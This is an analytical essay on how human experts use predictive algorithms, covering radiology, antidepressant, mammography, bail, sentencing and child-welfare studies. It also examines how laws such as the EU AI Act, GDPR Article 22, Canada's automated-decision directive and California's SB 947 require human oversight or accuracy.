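Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) made private information part of their experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The algorithm, published in 2019, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several conditions. It had no access to the clinical history, which consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

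Radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw the algorithm's predictions, the clinical history, both or neither. Most worked through all four arrangements in random order, with different patients in each. A group of 33 read every patient under all four arrangements, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again. Another 35 read each case first without the algorithm and then with it. For each medical condition, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

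Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient using the X-ray and the history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' probability estimates averaged above 50%, so accuracy here means agreement with that panel. The main results concern two broad findings: a cloudy area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the center of the chest.

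The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would give the higher probability to the right patient 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the algorithm's prediction and a radiologist's assessment would raise that figure to 88%.

Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdict. The algorithm's predictions produced no significant improvement on average, even though the radiologists moved their probabilities 18% closer to the algorithm's. They also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

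The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. The predictions helped when the algorithm gave a condition a low probability and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the judgments of those who had been correctly confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the algorithm.

### Why the predictions did harm

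By Blackwell's theorem, an extra prediction can't make someone who follows Bayes' rule do worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for departures from Bayes' rule and found two.

The radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight. In the model that best fits their answers, a prediction that should have quadrupled the odds multiplied them by only about 1.4. This mistake alone wastes information but could not have made decisions worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough will correct some wrong decisions without making any right ones wrong.

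The harm came from radiologists treating the algorithm's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. This mistake is a more general form of the double-counting described earlier, and it can lead people to revise their beliefs in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition and the algorithm gives one patient a 30% chance. On its own, the prediction is mild evidence that the condition is present. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that usually leads the algorithm to predict 60%, then 30% is surprisingly low. The radiologist should become less worried, but one who ignores the overlap becomes more worried.

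The researchers estimate that the prediction pointed in the wrong direction in this way in 22.5% of assessments, and that accuracy fell in those cases. Conflicting aims do not easily explain this. A radiologist with an unusual cutoff might make odd recommendations, but would have no reason to report less accurate probabilities. Lack of effort is not an obvious explanation either, because offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the results.

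### Why dividing the cases worked better

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should assess each patient, given the algorithm's prediction. The choices were the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient and the algorithm's prediction cost nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a missed condition was about twice as bad as a false alarm.

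When the algorithm predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, radiologists did better with the prediction than without it, but the algorithm alone did better still. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the algorithm, and did best without seeing the prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction was therefore seldom the best choice in either case.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the algorithm should decide almost every case if missing one costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, a radiologist should be involved in 51% of cases, usually working without the algorithm. The most accurate division of cases reduces errors and saves about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having radiologists read everything unaided.

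These proportions depend on the radiologists' mistakes. Radiologists who followed Bayes' rule should see the prediction in every case they handle, and the best policy would involve them in far more cases whenever missing a condition would do serious harm. Training radiologists better might therefore help more than dividing the cases better, but the experiment did not test training.

The policy also depends on the algorithm, which is now seven years old. It would presumably be best to let a more accurate algorithm decide more of the cases alone, and one that could use the clinical history would remove part of the radiologists' advantage. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to generative AI. The study also analyzed one condition at a time, while hospital radiologists report on the whole image.

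### Choosing an antidepressant

A recommendation can also leave average performance unchanged because clinicians make little use of it when it is right and perform worse when it is wrong. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best one (1).

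Each clinician made 5 choices without a recommendation and 12 with one. The recommendations supposedly came from machine-learning models, but the researchers had written them so that two-thirds were right.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with any recommendation | 0.356 |
| Clinicians with a correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with a wrong recommendation | 0.299 |
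| Following every recommendation | 0.667 |

Clinicians' scores fell by a statistically significant amount after wrong recommendations, but the rise after correct ones was too small to distinguish from chance. The score was even lower, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation listing the features of the patient's history behind it. Clinicians were about as confident in their choices after wrong recommendations as after correct ones.

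With advice from the simulated system, clinicians scored far below the system itself, but no lower overall than clinicians alone. The comparison with the system is somewhat artificial because the researchers chose its accuracy. They also told the clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how reliable the advice was, and a cautious one might reasonably ignore most of it. The study is better evidence that wrong advice can mislead experienced prescribers than that an established tool would fail to help them.

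### Breast screening, where AI has helped

Some of the best evidence for combining people and AI comes from studies of real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomized trials.

Many screening programs, including Germany's, have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support.

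Among the first 80,033 women screened, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, summarizes the later results. Detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do.

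Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The panel considers such cancers unlikely to explain the increase, since most of the additional cancers were small but invasive. If screening with AI detects harmful cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screening rounds. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the difference was not statistically significant.

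MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI alone. The comparison with standard reading is more useful for a screening program that won't let software decide alone, and in that comparison the radiologists with AI found more cancers with less work.

The trial also used AI differently from the chest X-ray experiment. Besides advising radiologists, the software determined which mammograms got a second reader. This selection could have helped even if radiologists used the advice poorly, but the overall results don't separate the two effects.

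In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its risk score was above a set level, the case went to a conference for discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found this better than conventional reading. Because the radiologists formed their first opinions without the AI, they could not rely on its answer or count it twice at that stage.

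## Are conflicting aims the cause in courts and child-welfare offices?

Radiologists reading the same X-ray all want the right diagnosis, whereas judges and caseworkers are more likely to have different aims from an algorithm's designer. The conflict in Xu's model should therefore be easiest to find in courts and child-welfare offices. But most of the evidence from those places shows what people decided, not why. Someone may overrule an algorithm because they have different aims, know more, or are mistaken.

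### Two caseworkers with the same record

The caseworker with the 70% cutoff, whose impressions are right 80% of the time, closes 26 of 100 reports with a prediction of 90%, and 18 of those 26 warranted investigation. A second caseworker shares the agency's 50% cutoff and has equally reliable impressions, but believes they are right 95% of the time. After a reassuring impression, the second caseworker puts the probability that a report warrants investigation at 32%, when it is really 69%, and closes the report. The second caseworker also closes 26 reports and makes the same 18 mistakes.

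On these reports, the agency could not tell the two apart even if it knew the truth about every family. In practice it knows much less, because nobody visits the families whose reports caseworkers close. Court records have the same gap, since a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. *Man and machine*, a 2026 paper on AI and judicial decisions, adds that judges often consider more than the risk of reoffending, so a researcher who compares their decisions with a forecast may mistake a different aim for an error.

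Reports with a low prediction do separate the two caseworkers:

| | 100 reports with a prediction of 90% | 100 reports with a prediction of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to investigate | Closes 26 | Closes all 100 |
| Overconfident | Closes 26 | Investigates 26, of which 8 warrant it |

The reluctant caseworker overrules the algorithm in only one direction, while the overconfident one does so in both. This difference distinguishes them only if each caseworker applies one cutoff to all families. A caseworker who is reluctant to investigate some families and eager to investigate others could also overrule the algorithm in both directions while judging the probabilities correctly.

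### A test for mistakes

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan worked out when decisions reveal a mistake, whatever the decision-maker's cutoff and private information. If a judge assesses risk correctly and jails everyone above a cutoff, the average risk of the people they release must be at or below the cutoff, and that of the people they jail at or above it. So if the judge applies the same cutoff to two groups, the people released from one can't be riskier on average than the people jailed from the other.

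Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants who live out of state, and 3 of the 60 fail to return to court. If the court assigns cases at random, a researcher can estimate how many of the other 40 would have failed to return by comparing this judge with a more lenient one. Say the lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 6 fail to return. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining 10 might also have failed to return, so the total for every 100 such defendants would be between 6 and 16. Subtracting the 3 failures among those the first judge released leaves between 3 and 13 among the 40 he detained, a rate of at most 32.5%.

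If 40% of the local defendants whom the first judge releases fail to return, no single cutoff can explain these decisions. The judge is releasing people with an average risk of 40% and jailing people with an average risk of 32.5% or less, so the judge must be misjudging the risk.

But the judge might go easier on local defendants for reasons unrelated to risk, such as concern for the families who depend on their wages. The researcher must therefore decide before running the test which characteristics may affect what a judge wants and which may affect only what the judge predicts. Rambachan applied the test to pretrial release in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Some cutoff and some private information could explain the other judges' decisions, but so could mistakes the test cannot detect.

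*Revealed Information* (2024) asks which combinations of preferences and initial beliefs about reoffending could explain a judge's bail decisions, if the judge had some information about the defendants. The method can rule out combinations, but several may remain. For example, a judge who releases many people may tolerate risk or start with a low estimate of it.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines whether simple rules can reproduce a judge's decisions and whether those rules stay the same over time. Xu's model depends on this stability because it gives each person a fixed cutoff. But a stable rule could equally be a habitual shortcut for predicting risk. The paper cites a 2001 British study in which a few cues, applied in a consistent order, described bail decisions well. Either a fixed cutoff or a habitual shortcut would fit that result.

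### Young defendants in Virginia

The best evidence of conflicting aims comes from criminal sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies a risk score that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies. The score added up points for factors such as age, sex, employment and criminal record to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years. Judges made the final decision, but the state recommended that the quarter of defendants with the lowest scores receive an alternative to jail or prison, or in some cases a short jail term instead of prison.

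The judges responded to the score. Defendants who barely qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one.

Stevenson and Doleac then compared defendants who were eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after courts introduced it. Overall incarceration among eligible defendants did not change, because sentences became longer for high scorers and shorter for low scorers. Reoffending should have fallen if this change had put more of the people most likely to reoffend in prison, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

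Part of the explanation is how judges treated young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tended to get high scores. But courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame for what they do. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants' sentences rose by 12% relative to older defendants' and would have risen by 53% under full compliance.

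Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether reoffending did not fall because prison made people more likely to reoffend later, or because the score was too weak. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The score did sort many defendants by risk, but even under ideal conditions its predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Its potential benefit may therefore have been modest even without the leniency toward young people.

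In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac describe the judges' departures from the recommendations as "suggestive of alternative objectives". Their simulation suggests that if judges had always complied, fewer people would have been incarcerated, but young people would have received longer sentences.

This is preference misalignment, but the gap depends on the defendant's age. Xu's model can account for this by treating young and older defendants as separate problems, each with its own cutoffs. It is harder to say that the judges made the decisions worse, because sentencing has aims besides preventing crime, such as punishing in proportion to blame, and the score measured only the risk of reoffending. Not all the leniency can be attributed to judges, because many sentences come from plea agreements that prosecutors negotiate.

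### Bail judges who overrule the score

Bail decisions offer a cleaner comparison because the law gives judges a narrower goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. The judges see a tool's score from 1 to 6 for each risk and its recommendation to release or detain. The version studied was in use from 2016 to early 2020.

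Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but wants to release more or fewer would perform the same as the algorithm on this test. The researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges with different release rates to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

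On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released people who missed a court date or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the version of their paper published in 2025.

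These results are hard to reconcile with Xu's explanation. Someone who reasons correctly and applies one cutoff to everyone would never do worse than the algorithm on this test, however extreme their cutoff. In the earlier example, 18 of the 26 reports that the reluctant caseworker closes warranted investigation. If the agency had closed 26 of the 100 reports at random, about 23 would have warranted it. The caseworker's impressions are informative, so the caseworker would qualify as skilled on this test, even though the agency would prefer that they close no reports.

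The judges who did worse than the algorithm must therefore have been misreading the evidence or applying different cutoffs to different defendants. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be lenient toward young people at bail too. They suggest that earlier research, including a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, may therefore have overestimated judges' mistakes. In that simulation, an algorithm for pretrial detention cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at defendants of different ages, races, education levels and charges, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. Conflicting aims are therefore an unlikely explanation in this city, though these checks can't rule out every aim a judge might have.

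Some direct evidence also points to mistakes. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. After a different defendant who was already on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people, but the behavior of those they released did not detectably improve. They were also more likely to set money bail, which can keep low-risk people in jail because they lack cash and free high-risk people who can pay.

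The skilled judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they appear to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups were alike in age, politics and experience, so a court could not easily identify the skilled judges from their résumés.

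The comparison leaves out any harm from the judges' cutoffs, because Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed. They measured how well the judges choose whom to release, but not whether they release the right number. Judges in this city release very different shares of defendants, and some may release far more or far fewer than the tool's designers would like.

### When a score changes very little

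*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Across about 1,900 cases, the judge saw the score in a randomly chosen subset before deciding between a signature bond (a written promise to return) and a cash bond. Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Only one judge took part, so the result may not apply to other judges.

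Imai and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations under different assumptions about how bad a needlessly harsh decision is relative to a missed court date or new crime. The researcher has to choose those weights because they can't be derived from records of arrests and court dates.

Xu suggests that the model "may explain" the results of this trial, the Virginia study and the antidepressant experiment described earlier, but none of these studies tested the model. A test would need to measure the cutoffs of the designer and the human decision-maker, and how much information the human has that the algorithm lacks.

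When an algorithm's scores don't change decisions, that is weak evidence of conflicting aims, because this can happen even when everyone shares the same aims. If a caseworker uses the agency's cutoff and her own impressions are right 80% of the time, she would be right to follow those impressions whenever the algorithm's prediction is between 20% and 80%. An algorithm whose predictions all fell in that range would not change any of her decisions.

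Xu describes the tools in both court studies as having "barely influenced" judges' decisions. That fits the Wisconsin trial, but in Virginia the score changed who went to prison without changing how many did. The antidepressant experiment fits the model even less well. The clinicians chose among 24 drugs, nobody measured how their aims differed from those of the specialists who rated the drugs, and their choices got worse after wrong advice. Being misled by bad advice is a problem with using information, and it can happen to someone who has exactly the same aims as the designer.

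### Cutoffs that move

Xu's model assumes that a person's cutoff stays the same whatever the algorithm predicts, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, as they would if judges fear blame.

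Something similar may have happened with a second risk score in Virginia, for people convicted of sex offenses. The score could only lengthen the recommended sentence range, yet sentences fell on average after the state introduced it. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame for being lenient, but they did not test this.

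Seeing a risk score may also lead people to give risk more weight in their decisions. Green and Chen (2020) found this effect in an online experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. The participants were members of the public, and trained officials may react less. But if the effect holds for officials too, measurements of caseworkers' cutoffs taken before an agency introduced an algorithm might no longer apply afterwards.

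### Allegheny County: overruling the score in both directions

When the technical fault in Allegheny County produced wrong scores, caseworkers overruled both scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Reluctance to investigate would explain only why they closed reports the program had flagged by mistake. Overconfidence could explain why they investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, but not why investigators so often went on to open cases for those families. Most likely, the caseworkers knew things the faulty scores did not reflect.

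Caseworkers may still have closed some flagged reports partly out of reluctance to investigate, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could not see what would have happened if someone had visited those families. Some calls may not have described anything the law counts as abuse. In others, the caseworker may have thought the probability was too low to justify the intrusion of an investigation, even though the agency would have wanted one.

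Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions at the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone, and found that it was 9% with caseworkers deciding. In interviews, caseworkers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

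This could reflect either caseworkers' information or their aims. One caseworker may judge that the same score means a lower probability of harm for a Black family, believing that Black families have longer records partly because the authorities have watched them more closely. Another may accept the score but set a higher cutoff, requiring stronger evidence before sending an investigator to a family from a group that the agency already investigates heavily. Both would narrow the gap, and we cannot tell from the figures which did more. A smaller gap also does not by itself prove that decisions were more accurate.

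### Colorado: choosing different children

The randomized trial in Colorado comes closest to a direct test of whether discretion helps. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into a single measure of harm. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams had the score, a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the score had no effect. The 21% fall in injury admissions is less certain, because it would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

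The gains came from teams choosing different children to investigate at each level of risk, not from following the score. Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of cases, but they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Children whose reports teams closed without investigating later suffered somewhat less harm if the team had the score, which suggests that teams had become better at recognizing who was safe. Among the children teams did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%.

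When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new or old in their notes. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where the team noted uncertainty or talked for at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of it, which would be the opposite of effort crowd-out.

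These results give no sign of a harmful difference in cutoffs, and the setting may have left little room for one. Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, probably because staff, money and the law limited how many they could take on. When that number is roughly fixed, a general reluctance to investigate matters less, and the main task is to choose the right families. About five people also had to agree on each decision, which may have kept any one person's preferences from deciding a case.

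The main mismatch in Colorado seems to have been that the agency wanted to prevent harm, while the algorithm predicted whether a child would be removed from home. The teams appear to have corrected for this by considering whether another visit would help. Xu's model has no such mismatch to correct, because the algorithm predicts exactly what the designer wants to know.

The trial is stronger evidence that the score helped the teams than that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone. Grimon and Mills considered a hypothetical rule under which the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated, and they made assumptions in its favor. For example, if a team without the score had investigated a child whom the rule would have passed over, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. The teams with the score still did slightly better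 than this rule, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Grimon and Mills also examined whether a rule requiring investigation at the top of the scale would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the overall average when the teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Without the score, the teams were missing some children in serious danger, and seeing it seems to have fixed most of the problem without a rule.

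### The overseers' own biases

People kept in the loop bring their prejudices to the decision. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar scores. Teams with the score investigated the two groups at about the same rate. The trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups behind this comparison, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

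Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities across Virginia, but the gap between Black and white defendants grew in the courts that responded to the score most. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Like the leniency toward young people, this treats groups differently, but courts have no comparable tradition to justify it.

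In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. It had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own biases still affected whom they picked.

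The participants who followed discriminatory advice may not have noticed the pattern, which would be a failure to use information, or they may have noticed and not minded. Interviews with professionals suggest that aims played some part, since the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a regulator relies on such people to catch discrimination, it gives them the final say even though their priorities differ from its own.

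## Do actual laws impose the rules that the models warn against?

The European Union's AI Act also relies on human overseers to catch discrimination and other harms. Xu reads its Article 14 as a human-in-the-loop rule under which the designer must "always delegate", but the wording is weaker. The Act does not require the greatest possible accuracy either. Some laws in Canada, California and elsewhere do require a person to decide, but most cover one kind of decision, such as firing a worker or refusing to pay for medical treatment.

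### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main duties for "high-risk" systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will begin on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

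If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Under the 2024 version of the Act, older systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030.

Xu's model has a single designer, but the Act splits that role between a "provider", who builds the system, and a "deployer", such as an agency or employer, who uses it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. Under Article 14, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output in any particular situation,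 stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if it appears to create a serious risk. Beyond these duties, the deployer may organize oversight as it likes. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and describe how they will oversee it.

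### A power to overrule is not a duty to decide

Xu cites the European Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. This requirement gives someone the power to overrule the system but does not oblige anyone to decide each case. Article 14's special rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features supports this narrower reading. Under that rule, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. If Article 14 already required a person to approve every output, the rule would only have needed to add the second person.

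Still, a deployer could comply in a way that makes Xu's reading true in practice. Suppose the agency has 100 reports with a prediction of 90% and investigates all of them unless an overseer objects. If the overseer is the caseworker with the 70% cutoff and reads every report, they reverse 26 decisions and 80 of the 100 decisions are right, the same as under delegation. If they read a random tenth of the reports, about 89 decisions are right. If the agency appoints a supervisor who shares its 50% cutoff and whose impressions are as reliable as the caseworker's, the supervisor reverses nothing and 90 decisions are right.

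In each arrangement, someone has the power to overrule the system. The Act requires overseers to be competent but does not require them to share the deployer's aims, and the deployer is free to pick people who do. Reading a tenth of the reports is less certain to be enough, because an overseer can't reverse a decision they never see, and a regulator might conclude that "any particular situation" means someone must be available for every case. No court has had to decide this, because the duty does not apply yet.

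A rule that lowered accuracy could still serve the Act's purpose. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is different from raising the share of correct decisions.

### Two people to confirm a match

The two-person rule for biometric identification is a strict human-in-the-loop rule. Suppose a system flags 100 people as matches, and 90 of those matches are correct. Two people check each match. Each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and confirms a match only if it looks correct to them.

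| | Actions against the wrong person | Correct matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every match | 10 | 0 |
| One person must confirm | 2 | 18 |
| Two people must confirm | 0.4 | 32.4 |

With two people confirming, about 67 of the 100 outcomes are right, compared with 90 if the deployer acts on every match. Which rule is best depends on how much worse it is to act against the wrong person than to miss a correct match. If it is more than nine times as bad, the two-person rule is best. Between 2.25 and nine times, requiring one person is best, and below 2.25 the deployer should act on every match. Legislators who worry about innocent people being stopped or turned away could reasonably choose the two-person rule.

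But the Act lets EU or national law waive the second confirmation in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do some of the worst damage. Article 26 separately prevents police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a system's match in recorded material. It requires something besides the match, but it doesn't require two people to confirm it.

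### What counts as accurate enough?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The same article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, so the legislators could have demanded maximum accuracy in similar terms but did not. Xu names no law that imposes an accuracy mandate, and describes such mandates only in general terms, as requiring an algorithm to be "truthful" regardless of who receives its predictions.

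The provider must publish the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in its instructions. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. These figures describe the system on its own, so a provider could report them all correctly without anyone knowing whether a deployer's staff make better or worse decisions with the system.

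The Act sets no minimum accuracy percentage, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. If a later standard defined "appropriate" as a number that the algorithm had to reach on its own, it could cause the kind of harm calculated earlier for a 75% minimum.

Some laws already set a minimum accuracy. For glucose monitors that can send readings directly to an automatic insulin pump, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require the maker to show, with statistical confidence, that more than 87% of readings fall within 20% of a reference blood measurement. The test measures the device alone, which makes sense when a pump acts on the reading without a person in between. Xu's argument against accuracy mandates does not apply in that case, because a pump has no aims of its own.

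The US Drug Enforcement Administration lets a doctor use a fingerprint or another biometric as one of the two proofs of identity needed to sign an electronic prescription for a controlled drug, but only if the software accepts the wrong person no more than once in 1,000 comparisons. This too is a test of the software alone. The rule sets no equivalent limit on how often the software rejects the right person, so a designer can meet the 1-in-1,000 limit by allowing more false rejections.

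The FDA takes a different approach to software that marks suspicious areas on medical images for a doctor to review. The maker has to show that the software improves the performance of the people who read the images, but the rules set no fixed percentage. A more accurate algorithm would fail if it made its users perform worse. This is the better test when a person makes the decision, although readers who know they are in a study may look more carefully than usual.

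Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires some websites to check users' ages by a method that is "highly effective" at telling children from adults. The requirement covers both the kind of check and the way the website uses it. The regulator, Ofcom, issued guidance in January 2025 but did not set a percentage that a method must reach to count as highly effective.

### Laws that require a person for certain decisions

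Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people from decisions made solely by automated means if the effects are legal or similarly significant. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An organization relying on either of those two exceptions can therefore automate every case and provide a human only for people who ask.

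Adding a person who merely passes on the result might not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list when automated decisions are allowed, keeping the same three grounds.

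A Canadian rule comes closest to the one in Xu's model. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Canada's Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has amended several times since, sorts federal systems into four levels by likely impact. An agency may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. This exempts minor decisions, but in a high-impact system the requirement applies whether the prediction is 50% or 90%. The agency could not act on predictions between 80% and 90% without a caseworker, although delegating to the reluctant caseworker does harm in that range.

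California enacted a narrower rule, SB 947 (the "No Robo Bosses Act"), on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer who "primarily" relies on such a system must have a person corroborate the result. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law does not define "primarily", so an employer might try to avoid this requirement by claiming to have given the output slightly less weight than something else.

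The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which a system flags a worker for chronic absence based on timecards. A reviewer checks the worker's file and finds that the worker is on protected leave, so the employer may not use the output. In this case, the reviewer has information the system lacks. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. A reviewer who looks only at the timecards might catch an arithmetic mistake but would learn nothing about the leave. They might also become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice.

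Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill of the same name in October 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom agreed unregulated automation could harm workers but objected to "overly broad restrictions" and to notices even for harmless tools. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring and promotion.

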